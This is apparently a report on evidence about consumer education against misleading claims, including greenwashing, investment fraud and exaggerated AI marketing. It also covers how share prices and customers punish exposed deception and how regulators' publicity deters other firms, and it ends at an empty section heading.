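On a simple average, suspicion rose by about six percentage points for the greenwashed advertisements and eight for the genuine ones. The lesson therefore made people slightly worse at telling the two apart. It also made them less willing to buy from KeepCup and Patagonia, but more confident that they could spot greenwashing.

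The study used only six advertisements, so the averages depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. The genuine ones also came from less familiar brands, which may have made them easier to doubt. But genuine claims often come from unfamiliar brands in real markets too, where a new firm with a better product has no reputation to rely on. The lesson may also have contributed to the problem, because it taught people to be wary of nature imagery, and both KeepCup's and Patagonia's advertisements used some.

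### Fraud lessons and reminders

Lessons about investment fraud have worked better. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) tested a three-minute video and a written version on a representative sample of 1,976 American adults. Both explained five techniques that fraudsters use: promising huge returns, posing as experts, saying many others have already invested, creating urgency, and giving small gifts so people feel obliged. Participants then rated how willing they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers adapted from real ones and in a legitimate offer copied from a large brokerage.

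Three months later, half of those who had received a lesson got it again in the other format as a reminder. After six months, everyone rated a larger set of offers.

| Average willingness to invest (1–10) | No lesson | Text only | Video only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, immediately | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 | – |
| Legitimate offer, immediately | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 | – |
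| Fraudulent offers, after six months | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

At first the lessons reduced interest in the fraudulent offers by more than 40% and in the legitimate one by 7% to 12%, so most of the effect was better judgement. Six months later, a single lesson had no detectable effect. Among people who also got a reminder, interest in fraudulent offers was still 9.5% lower than in the control group, and interest in legitimate ones was not significantly lower. The reminder may have made the original lesson last longer, or it may just have worked as a more recent lesson. Burke and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not test anyone three months after a single lesson.

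The reminder helped mainly people who already had higher financial literacy or did better on cognitive tests. Among the third with the lowest cognitive scores, the written lesson alone seems to have backfired, because six months later they saw less risk of losing money in fraudulent investments than similar people who had been taught nothing did. Every group was still more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate offers, though no real money was involved.

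The fraud lessons probably improved judgement more than the Irish greenwashing lesson did because the false offers, unlike the true one, displayed several of the warning signs that participants had just learned. Honest and dishonest green advertisements often use the same pictures and words, and technology claims are usually more like green ones. Teaching buyers to distrust impressive percentages would equally hurt a vendor that measured its accuracy and one that invented the figure. It would be better to teach buyers to ask how the vendor measured its figure, but that helps only if the vendor has to answer.

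### The dispute over financial education

Governments have taught personal finance for decades, which makes it the best-studied form of general buyer education. Researchers still disagree about whether it works. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Von der Heyde Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) combined 201 earlier studies and found that education explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour. Effects were weaker in low-income groups, and even courses with many hours of teaching had a negligible effect after 20 months.

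*Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022) reached a much more favourable conclusion from 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 participants. It found that education improved both knowledge and behaviour, even after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The 2020 version estimated an average effect at least three times as large as that in earlier work.

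Part of the disagreement is about presentation, because a useful change can sound negligible when it is reported as a share of variation. If half of an untaught group saves regularly and 53% of an equally large taught group does, teaching explains about 0.1% of the variation in saving. Whether that three-percentage-point increase is worth having depends on what the lesson costs.

The reviews also drew on different evidence, as Kaiser and colleagues included only randomised experiments and had many more of them, while the earlier review combined a wider mix of study designs. An average across many trials can be positive even if the effect of every course eventually fades, so the newer review does not rule out the long-term decay that the older one found. Von der Heyde Fernandes and colleagues saw a role for "just-in-time" education, given shortly before a specific decision. The fraud trial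 is consistent with this advice, since its lessons worked well immediately but hardly at all later.

Even the favourable review is only indirect evidence about misleading claims. According to *The Meta-Analysis of Financial Education Programs*, a summary from the financial-literacy research centre GFLEC, the benefits were clearest for budgeting, saving and credit. People who learn to budget do not usually face a seller who is trying to stop them from applying what they learned.

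Lynch and Netemeyer have since found large effects themselves. Netemeyer, Lynch, Lichtenstein and a colleague (2024) compared students who took a personal-finance course with students who took a health course or neither. The finance course increased both what students knew and what they thought they knew, but only the increase in what they thought they knew explained the changes in their behaviour. Confidence may help someone open a savings account, but it is riskier for a buyer judging advertisements, who may become more confident without becoming more accurate, as the Irish participants did.

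### Sellers adapt too

In *Against Financial-Literacy Education* (2008), the legal scholar Lauren Willis made the more basic objection that sellers can change their products and sales methods faster than teachers can design a course and reach the public. Sellers also have more money, and they speak to buyers when they are deciding, by which time a lesson may be years old.

The fraud trial's six-month results were much the same when Burke and colleagues counted only offers that participants had not seen before, so people had learned more than how to recognise two particular scams. However, those offers came from the researchers. The trial did not test whether people could recognise a pitch that a fraudster had rewritten to avoid the video's five warning signs.

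Willis's objection applies more strongly to training people to recognise AI-generated pictures, because this training relies on mistakes that the next image generator may not make. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier training that made people nearly 20 percentage points better at identifying fake faces but five points worse at recognising real ones. The study's own 30-minute session for 32 US intelligence analysts avoided that side effect. The instructor pointed out errors such as malformed hands and impossible shadows, but also warned against relying on any single clue. Overall accuracy rose by nine points from 72%. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14 points, although with so few analysts the true gain could be anywhere from about one point to 28.

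The session shows that training does not have to make people suspicious of everything. But the analysts took the second test immediately after the training, on the same kind of images, so the result does not show how long the skill would last as image generators improve.

### What AI literacy changes

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are generally keener to use it. In one of its seven studies, 234 students answered 25 questions about AI and then rated how much they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). Students who answered ten more questions correctly gave reliance ratings about half a point lower on average. Studies with larger and more varied samples found the same pattern.

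Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who does not know how a program produces a joke may be awed that it can. In another study, people with less knowledge were more willing than others to let AI do tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column. They were less willing than others to let it do tasks such as checking facts.

Education may not do much to protect buyers from AI washing. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI thought it was less capable than others did, and feared it more. Correcting exaggerated beliefs about what AI can do might therefore leave much of its appeal intact. The researchers measured knowledge but did not teach it, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the pattern.

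Sellers can also use these findings. Tully and colleagues suggest that companies present AI as magical to less knowledgeable customers, though they warn against exploiting those customers. *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (American Marketing Association, 2025) cautioned that this approach may lead customers to overestimate what AI can do.

The pattern may also be narrower than it first appeared. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth*, reanalysed the study that asked 401 people which AI tools they had used. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link with knowledge was weak and depended on which other factors the analysis accounted for. It was strong for image generators, scheduling tools, website builders and health apps. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the knowledge test had 32% lower odds of having tried one of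 these. Many of those products would work in some form without AI, so their makers have more room to exaggerate its role.

Studies that teach people about AI have mostly measured trust. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training and afterwards reported higher AI literacy than a control group of 133. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because both sets of materials discussed AI's limitations. Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted AI too much to begin with. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that AI literacy adjusts trust rather than simply raising it.

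The most promising result comes from a warning given just before people need it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, asked 3,208 Americans to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read that chatbots can be set up to persuade people and may present information selectively. Without the warning, opinions moved by about eight points out of 100, and the warning roughly halved this shift. Telling people which side the chatbot would take did not significantly improve on the general warning.

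The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. That is encouraging, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it also made people harder to persuade with accurate information. Shoppers may react differently from people discussing politics. Few sellers would volunteer to display the warning beside their own claims, so a disclosure rule would probably have to require it.

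No published trial appears to have tested lessons against AI washing. Frazier (2024), in *Consumer Protection Officials Should Learn From OnlyFans*, proposed that US state attorneys general define terms such as "AI agent" and publish plain guides to new AI products, but offered no evidence that such guides work. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes what a proper test of AI-literacy teaching would need, including a comparison with ordinary instruction and a later check on people's decisions. It cites research in which lessons against misinformation began to lose their effect after about 13 days. A trial on AI washing should also include honest claims from unfamiliar companies, because the Irish lesson led people to doubt them.

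Recognising a false claim may not be enough to change what people buy. *AI-washing* (2025) reports an experiment in which 401 participants learned both what a company said about its use of AI and what it really did. They did not significantly penalise a company that falsely claimed to use AI, though they were much less willing to buy from one that secretly used AI than from one that honestly said it used none.

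### Business buyers

An organisation can often test a product before paying for it, which few consumers can do with software that costs thousands. Procurement guidance for purchasing staff can make such tests routine. The British government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise public bodies to describe their problem instead of specifying a solution. A vendor then gains little from calling its product AI, because the buyer is comparing results. Von Felten and colleagues, who ran the computer-mouse experiment, suggest that procurement guidelines could also require independent tests of AI claims.

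Even an honestly reported test result may not apply to the buyer's own work, so a pilot on the buyer's own cases is more informative. A pilot of a few hundred cases can expose a large exaggeration but not a small one. Suppose a vendor claims that its software reads invoices with 99% accuracy, and a company tries it on 300 of its own. If the claim is true, the software should misread about three. At 90% accuracy it would misread about 30, and the exaggeration would be obvious. At 98% it would misread about six, but software that really is 99% accurate would misread six or more in about one such pilot in 12, so six errors would not be strong evidence against the claim.

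In a pilot of invoice-processing software, the buyer should choose the invoices, because a vendor could pick easy ones. The buyer also needs to know the right answers, which is simple for invoices but much harder for hiring software, since nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. A pilot may also fail to reveal that people are secretly doing the software's work, because they could produce excellent results until the customer needs ten times as many.

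A contract can cover some of what a pilot misses. The buyer can demand full details of the vendor's tests and a new test after each major update. The buyer can also make part of the payment depend on measured performance, so that the vendor loses money if the product falls short, without a regulator having to act.

Small firms rarely have the staff for this, and resemble consumers in this respect. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that taught owners of very small businesses in Nigeria about fraudsters who impersonate digital payment companies. The results suggest that short lessons can help such firms. The owners' knowledge improved, and they trusted the genuine services more rather than becoming suspicious of all of them. Impersonation is a favourable case, however, because the customer can go back to a real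 company, whereas an exaggerated AI product may have no honest version.

Nobody appears to have run a similar trial of procurement guidance, so the case for pilots and contract terms rests mainly on reasoning. Large buyers could still help small ones at little cost by publishing their pilot results, if their contracts allow it.

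## Do customers and investors punish firms that are caught?

Publishing the results of a failed pilot hurts a software vendor only if other buyers act on them. Economists have mostly studied such reactions through share prices, because these reflect investors' expectations of a firm's future earnings, including any sales they think it will lose. Direct evidence on customers is scarcer. A firm that deceives the people it trades with can lose several times the amount of its fine, but some exposed deceptions have cost firms almost nothing.

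### From a fall in the share price to a reputational loss

Event studies like Hamilton's on the Toxics Release Inventory measure how much value a firm loses on bad news, after adjusting for market-wide movements. Suppose a company worth 1,000 has an adjusted loss of 80 on the day a newspaper reports that it misled investors.

Only part of that loss is reputational. Investors may expect the company to pay 10 in fines, refunds and legal settlements. They will also correct their view of its profits. If the company had reported sales it never made, its shares were too expensive by, say, 20, and would have fallen by that much even if nobody minded the lie. Researchers attribute the rest to reputation:

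80 − 10 − 20 = 50

The 50 is what the company will lose because people trust it less. Customers may leave or demand lower prices, and lenders may charge more interest.

Researchers calculate the reputational loss by subtraction, so any error in the other figures makes it wrong too. If investors actually expected penalties of 30, the reputational loss is 30, not 50. The estimate can also include profits the company loses by giving up a lucrative practice, or the effect of unrelated bad news from the same day. If the news leaks early, the estimate is too low because some of the loss happens before researchers start measuring.

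The correction for inflated value is especially hard to estimate. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, give the example of a firm that reports earnings of 11 instead of 10. If investors value it at 15 times its earnings, they pay 165 instead of 150, and the value falls by 15 when they learn the truth. But if the false figures also made the firm seem to be growing quickly, investors may then pay only 12 times earnings, or 120, so the value falls by 45. A researcher who kept the multiple at 15 would count the extra 30 as lost reputation, when investors had only learned what the firm was worth. The problem is likely to be worst for technology firms, whose share prices depend heavily on expected growth.

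### Firms that mislead investors or customers

Karpoff and colleagues studied all 585 firms that US federal authorities pursued for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2002. Shares fell by an average of 25% on the day the first sign of trouble became public. They fell further on later news of investigations, charges and settlements. In total, the 384 firms with enough data lost an average of 38% of their value.

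| Part of the loss | Total for 384 firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Settlements with investors who sued | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Correction of inflated value | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Attributed to reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

To estimate the correction, the researchers multiplied each firm's largest yearly write-off during the case by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. Some write-offs had nothing to do with the deception, which makes the reputational loss look too small. Missing data has the same effect, because 190 of the firms failed or left the stock market before their cases ended. But the loss may also look too large, because the researchers count new financial controls and managers' lost time as reputational costs, and because an industry ratio does not reflect a collapse in one firm's expected growth. They report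 that even large changes to the ratio did not alter their main conclusion. The reputational estimate would have to be more than seven times too high for legal penalties to be the larger cost. These frauds were all serious enough for federal action, however, so the figures are weak evidence about milder exaggeration.

American cases are also hard to measure because they last more than four years on average, and news comes out in stages. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British cases, which are easier to measure. Until about 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only when they had finished it, and gave the offence and the penalty together. British shareholders hardly ever sued, so investors usually learned at once how much the firm would have to pay in total.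 The study excluded cases with leaks, unknown compensation or other company news, which left 40 of the 83 that involved listed firms.

| Average, as a share of the firm's value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Outsiders harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Change attributed to reputation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

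The gains in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the average fine, or five times fines and compensation together. Firms with larger penalties did not have larger reputational losses. Firms whose misconduct had clearly been profitable, such as those that sold unsuitable products, did not lose more either. This suggests that investors were not simply subtracting the profits those firms would have to give up, but the comparison covered 26 cases and could easily have missed a difference.

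The British result is less secure than it looks in the main table. When Armour and colleagues restored nearly all the cases they had excluded, the average fall for firms that harmed customers or investors halved to 1.3%, and it was still significant in only one of their two statistical tests. Only two of the original 26 cases concerned misleading advertisements.

### Why harm to outsiders costs less

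The British firms that harmed outsiders had mostly manipulated markets or failed to check for money laundering or report trades properly. Their own customers lost nothing, so they had little reason to leave or ask for better terms.

Polluters seem to get the same treatment. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms that broke environmental law lost market value, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. Excluding cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019),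 in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result, then found smaller share price falls and still no significant reputational penalty in more recent data. Investors who sold shares in the polluters listed in the Toxics Release Inventory were therefore probably expecting legal costs more than a loss of customers.

In a VoxEU column, Armour and his co-authors concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when a firm harms outsiders, because customers and investors add so little punishment of their own.

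An overstated technology claim usually deceives customers or investors, the groups whose distrust hurts a firm most, but the people it harms may be outsiders. If hiring software is less accurate than its vendor promised, some good applicants miss out on jobs, but the vendor's customer is the employer, who may be satisfied with the shortlist.

### Deceptive advertising

Deceptive advertising resembles exaggerated technology claims more closely than accounting fraud does. The economist Sam Peltzman studied firms that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused of deceptive advertising between 1960 and 1975. The agency could order them to stop but did not fine them, so fines cannot explain any fall in their share prices. In *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough*, Higgins and McChesney (2003) report that firms in Peltzman's 23 cases lost 1% to 2% of their value in the month before the complaint and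 about 2% in the month after.

Customers reacted less clearly than investors. *No Toothless Tigers at the FTC* (1982), a summary of Peltzman's work in the magazine *Regulation*, describes mostly weak or temporary effects on sales. Pepsodent toothpaste lost market share even though its maker won the case. Firms also tended to advertise less after a complaint, which would have reduced sales even if no customer had felt deceived. Peltzman called the size and speed of the share-price falls "a mystery". Investors may have overreacted, or may have expected the FTC to examine the firm's other advertisements more closely.

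Alan Mathios and Mark Plummer later examined 136 cases from 1963 to 1985 and found even larger losses, except that firms lost nothing when the FTC announced a complaint and a settlement at the same time.

Higgins and McChesney tried to explain the exception with a case about Wonder Bread. In a television advertisement from 2000, a boy eats a slice of the bread, and his sluggish brain cells, played by children, leap up to do his homework. The FTC took this as a claim that the calcium in the bread improves children's thinking, and said that the maker, Interstate Bakeries, had too little evidence for it. The company had already dropped the advertisement after eight to ten weeks because it was not working. When the FTC announced the case and the settlement in March 2002, neither the company's share price nor a rival baker's reacted significantly. Higgins and McChesney also found that the disputed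 claim had not increased sales, and they argue that exposing a claim that brought in no customers will not drive any away.

Both had worked as consultants for Interstate Bakeries on the case, though the company did not pay for the article. Two days of trading in one company's shares are also too noisy to rule out a loss of 1% or 2%. Another possible explanation is that investors take a settlement as a sign that the worst is over. In the federal fraud cases, shares fell by about 7% on average when authorities revealed and resolved a case on the same day, compared with 15% when they left it open. But the cases that ended quickly may have been less serious.

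The argument about Wonder Bread is still useful for technology claims. A vendor that puts "AI-powered" on a product people would have bought anyway gains little and risks little. A vendor that wins a hospital contract with a false accuracy figure risks much more, but only if the hospital finds out.

### Investors and AI washing

For AI washing, the most detailed evidence on share prices comes from China. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, followed about 2,300 listed companies outside finance and software from 2018 to mid-2025. They scored each company's AI talk by how often it used AI terms and how poorly its charts and slides supported the accompanying text, as judged by an AI model that reads images and text. They measured real investment using patents, software and data spending recorded as assets, and pay for technical staff. They classed a company as AI washing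 in a given quarter if its talk score was in the top 30% for its industry and its investment over the next four quarters was below the median. About 12% of their observations met both conditions.

| Change in return when the AI-talk score is one standard deviation higher | Three days before to three days after quarterly results | 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Companies not classed as AI washing | About +1.2 points | No significant change |
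| Extra change for companies classed as AI washing | No significant change | −7.4 points |

Talk therefore raised share prices briefly whether or not investment followed, and companies that did not invest lost much more later. The paper's text also describes an initial gain lasting three to six months, but its regressions test only the windows in the table. Wen and Guo report that Boyuan Li found a similar early gain among US companies, but that only real investment in AI was associated with higher long-run returns.

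This result is consistent with punishment but could also have other explanations. Whether a company counts as AI washing depends on its investment in the following year, which overlaps with the 180 days of returns. A company that runs into trouble for some other reason may cut its research budget while its shares are falling, and would then be counted as AI washing. The investment measures also cover research in general, not just AI. The later fall did not depend on anyone exposing a false claim, so it may reflect fading enthusiasm as much as lost trust.

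Even when the share price undergoes a genuine correction, the people responsible may not lose money. An executive who sells shares in the first few days keeps the gain, as does a company that issues new shares at the higher price. The buyers bear the loss. Wen and Guo found that short-term institutional investors bought into companies that talked a lot about AI, while long-term institutions held smaller stakes in companies classed as AI washing.

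Past experience does not seem to have deterred these companies either. Wen and Guo report that many had also talked more than their competitors about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, with no sign that they later built a business in either.

Investors who lose money after exaggerated AI claims can also sue, as they did over Cruise's driverless cars. American shareholders have to show that they lost money because the truth came out, so they usually sue after a sharp fall in the share price. Claims that investors ignore rarely reach court, so the price falls that lead to AI-related suits overstate what a typical exaggeration costs.

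These falls may also overstate reputational losses. If a company lied about its technology without misstating past earnings, it has nothing to write off, and the method that Karpoff, Lee and Martin used would treat almost the whole fall, apart from legal costs, as lost reputation. Much of the fall might instead come from investors realising that the company never had the technology. The suits can still add to the penalty. In the federal fraud cases, shares fell by a further 9% on average when investors sued, and firms paid more in settlements than in fines.

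### Customers and AI washing

The *AI-washing* experiment suggested that consumers are less troubled when a company exaggerates its use of AI than when it hides it. Participants imagined buying health insurance from a fictional company that said it did, or did not, use AI. They then imagined falling ill and getting less cover than they expected, and learned whether AI had calculated the amount. The table shows their average attitude to the company, from 1 (bad) to 7 (good).

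| | Company said it used AI | Company said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| It did use AI | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| It did not use AI | 2.44 | 3.39 |

In the study, a company that falsely denied using AI scored 1.27 points lower than one that truthfully denied it, but a company that falsely claimed to use AI scored only 0.05 points lower than one whose claim was true. Participants' feelings of betrayal followed the same pattern.

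A different comparison suggests a larger penalty for exaggeration. Two of the companies used no AI, and the one that claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower than the one that admitted it didn't. Some of that gap may reflect dislike of any insurer that advertises AI, since the company that truthfully said it used AI scored only 2.49. That score was already so low that a false claim had little room to reduce it further.

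The setting probably matters too. Someone whose insurer has just cut their cover may be relieved to hear that no AI was involved, whereas someone who paid extra for an AI product would not have got what they paid for. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people resent hidden AI in health insurance, but much weaker evidence that buyers forgive exaggeration.

### Can markets discipline exaggeration on their own?

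If reputational losses are much larger than fines, there may be less need for regulators. Karpoff, Lee and Martin say their results support critics of the tougher penalties for financial misconduct that the United States introduced in 2002. But they add that nobody can judge the right penalty without knowing how many firms escape detection.

Their figures show how much this matters. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, exposure cost it that dollar, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. If p is the chance of exposure, inflating the value by a dollar pays on average when

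1 − p > p(0.36 + 2.71)

which is true whenever p is below about 25%. Without the reputational loss, the break-even point would be about 74%. Reputation therefore does most of the work of deterrence, but only if at least a quarter of offenders get caught. Even then, the calculation treats shareholders as a single group, although those who sell before the exposure lose nothing.

The rate of detection is unknown, but a rough measure is the number of federal cases as a share of the number of firms that corrected their published accounts. That share was 40% over the whole period but only 15% to 25% a year from 1999 to 2002, at or below the break-even point. The measure is rough because some corrections fixed honest mistakes and some frauds never came to light. Exposure is probably less likely for claims about what software can do, because no auditor has to check them.

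Most of these studies also measure how markets respond to law enforcement, not how they would punish firms without it. The fraud cases include some evidence that investors react before any official charge. Shares fell most at the first warning sign, and more than half of the first warning signs identified were companies' own announcements of accounting problems. But listed companies make such announcements partly because the law requires them to publish audited accounts.

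A reputational sanction works only if people discover the falsehood, connect it with the right firm, remember it, care about it and can buy elsewhere. With AI, discovery is often the hardest part. The participants given an ordinary mouse, for example, never suspected that it was ordinary. People can also blame the wrong firm when a product contains several firms' software. If an app collects its users' location through a supplier's code, for instance, they see only the app's name. Customers who cannot tell which firm lied may avoid honest competitors as well.

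Customers can soon forget complaints against a firm. According to *Regulation*'s summary of Peltzman's work, two petrol brands, Chevron and Sunoco, lost market share only slowly and temporarily after FTC complaints. A small software company can also escape a bad reputation by closing and starting again under another name, which a large petrol brand cannot easily do.

Some customers care little when they learn that a claim was false. After Hyundai and Kia corrected their mileage ratings, for example, the price buyers would pay for the cars fell only slightly. Other customers do care but cannot switch vendors. A hospital that has spent a year connecting its records to a new system may have to keep it even if it no longer trusts the vendor, though it can still warn other hospitals if its contract allows.

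## What happens when authorities publicise offenders?

A contract may stop one hospital from warning others about a bad vendor, but a regulator can warn all of them at once. It can also warn the vendor's competitors that they could be punished too. Economists call the effect of punishing one firm on the conduct of others general deterrence. Regulators depend on this effect because they can pursue only a few of the firms that exaggerate. The best evidence that publicity can deter other firms comes from workplace safety.

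### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees workplaces in 29 states, and state agencies do the same job in the other 21. Together they inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of its ten regions. Only about 1% of inspections ended in a fine that large. Each release named the employer, described the hazards and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

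Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold to measure how this publicity affected other employers. A workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000. Comparing all places with and without a press release would mislead, because the worst offenders may cluster in areas where most employers are careless. OSHA did not announce the threshold, so employers could not aim to stay below it, and in an earlier draft Johnson (2017) found no sign of fines bunching on either side. Chance therefore largely decided which employers near the threshold exceeded it.

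In simplified form, Johnson estimated

V = α + γD + f(fine − threshold)

where V is the number of violations found when OSHA inspected a similar workplace nearby within the next three years, D is 1 if the original fine reached the threshold and 0 if it did not, and f allows for any gradual effect of larger fines. The sudden change at the threshold is γ. Johnson counted only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, because complaints and accidents trigger many of the others, and publicity could change how often people complain. The regional offices followed the rule loosely. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, which makes any effect harder to detect.

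After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 1.7 fewer violations, a 73% drop. The effect weakened with distance but reached about 50 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. Serious accidents also became rarer.

Johnson concluded that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. He explained the calculation to a trade magazine for Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and these found 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had found that inspecting a workplace reduces later violations there by 48%. The press release therefore did as much as

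311 × 0.30 / 0.48 ≈ 194

inspections, and the gap between 194 and 210 presumably comes from rounding. The 48% is the top of a range that starts at 28%, which would give 333 inspections. Johnson's 2017 draft, on the other hand, put the figure at a conservative 40. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. The threshold comparison largely addresses that objection, because other influences should be much the same on both sides of the threshold. His doubt that the effect would last is harder to dismiss. Johnson followed workplaces for three years, starting when the publicity was new and unexpected, and employers may get used to it. The first Trump administration ended the policy.

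### Pressure from workers and customers

After a release about a neighbour, employers in areas with strong unions improved substantially, whether or not their own staff had a union, while employers in areas with weak unions did not improve. Johnson's draft measured union strength by the share of workers in a county who belonged to a union, and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions by letting employees of unionised workplaces refuse to pay fees. The result held on both measures. The most likely explanation, given in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity gives workers more bargaining power. Unions also help workers report hazards, so some employers may have feared an inspection more than a dispute.

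This channel is weak for technology claims. A missing guardrail endangers the people who work beside it, but an invented accuracy figure mainly harms customers and may even raise the value of employees' shares. Few software engineers belong to unions. Some engineers know that a claim is false and may resign or report it, but they learn nothing about their own employer's product from a press release about a rival.

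Business customers could put pressure on offenders in place of workers. According to the Sanford School, Starbucks stopped buying from a maker of flavourings a week after OSHA publicised violations there. This is a single example, and Starbucks had a famous brand to protect, but a hospital or bank might be just as quick to drop a supplier if newspapers had reported its false claims.

Managers may also respond because they expect their own company to be next. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine. But an employer who read one of these releases also knew that an inspector could arrive at any time. Nobody routinely visits software companies to test whether their products are as accurate as advertised, so a manager who reads about a competitor's false claim has less reason to worry.

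### Corrections, published rulings and blacklists

Corrective advertising is meant to reach the people who believed a false claim, which a press release may not do. Warner-Lambert had advertised its mouthwash Listerine for decades as a protection against colds. The FTC ordered the company to state in about $10 million of future advertising that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats, and an appeals court largely upheld the order in 1977. Wilkie, McNeill and Mazis reviewed the results in *Marketing's "Scarlet Letter"* (1984). People used about 40% less mouthwash for colds and sore throats, but more than half of Listerine users still said its effectiveness against these ailments was a key reason they chose it.

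Appeals can delay a court-ordered correction for years. In 2006 a federal judge ordered the largest American cigarette companies to publish statements about the harm from smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. The companies appealed, often over the wording, and the advertisements did not begin until November 2017. In a national survey the following year, about 40% of adults said they had seen them. An AI product would go through many versions during an 11-year delay.

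The FTC now tends to require a cheaper correction, a message to existing customers. In two of its AI cases, it made the seller write to people who had bought or subscribed to the product. The message reaches people who paid but misses those still deciding whether to buy. It can also come late. The first of these cases, announced in September 2024, required a notice to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

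Self-regulators can act while an advertisement is still running. The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the American non-profit BBB National Programs, reviews national advertising and publishes its decisions. These decisions are not legally binding, but regulators and lawyers can cite them, as Fleischaker (2026) notes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*. She lists three recurring faults in AI advertising: features advertised as available before their release, demonstrations that show better performance than the product can sustain, and productivity figures based on users' impressions.

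In April 2025, for example, the NAD recommended that Apple change or drop the phrase "Available Now" for AI features, some of which Apple had not yet released. Two months later it objected to Microsoft's claim that 67% to 75% of users were more productive with its Copilot assistant, because the figures came from asking users how productive they felt. Both companies disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations. The process is quick and cheap, but it works best on large companies that advertise openly, since a sales pitch to a single hospital is unlikely to reach the NAD.

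A blacklist lasts longer than a news story, and a buyer can consult it just before signing a contract. The FTC, for example, publishes a list of banned debt collectors. The best evidence on such lists concerns people who owe tax. In *Shaming Tax Delinquents* (2018), Perez-Truglia and Troiano wrote to more than 34,000 people whose debts were already public in three US states. Making the debts more visible to neighbours led more people who owed under $2,500 to pay, but had no significant effect on those who owed more. If companies behave similarly, a listing will have the least effect where the false claim is most profitable, unless it also has legal consequences, such as exclusion from government contracts.

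### Britain's plan to name firms earlier

Regulators must also decide when to publish. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, names a firm under investigation only in "exceptional circumstances". In 2024 it proposed to name firms whenever doing so passed a broader "public interest test", before it had found any misconduct. Clifford Chance's *FCA drops name and shame proposals for regulated firms* (2025) explains that the FCA wanted to be more transparent and for its cases to educate and deter sooner.

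The FCA's first proposal would have given firms one business day's notice. The industry rejected the idea almost unanimously, according to CMS's *Regulator retreat*. The FCA then extended the notice to ten days and agreed to consider the effect on the firm, but it still abandoned the plan on 12 March 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted by Insurance Times (2025), it blamed a "lack of consensus". Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA drops name and shame and DI proposals* (2025) lists the smaller changes the FCA kept, which include confirming investigations that a firm or another regulator has already made public.

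The objection to early naming has some force, because in the American fraud cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied, share prices fell most at the first sign of trouble. Naming firms before the facts are established would therefore impose much of the reputational penalty on innocent firms too. But when a product changes quickly, a later warning may help few buyers. By the time an authority has proved that a piece of software never worked as advertised, most of its customers may have bought it, and the seller may have replaced it.

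### American cases against AI claims

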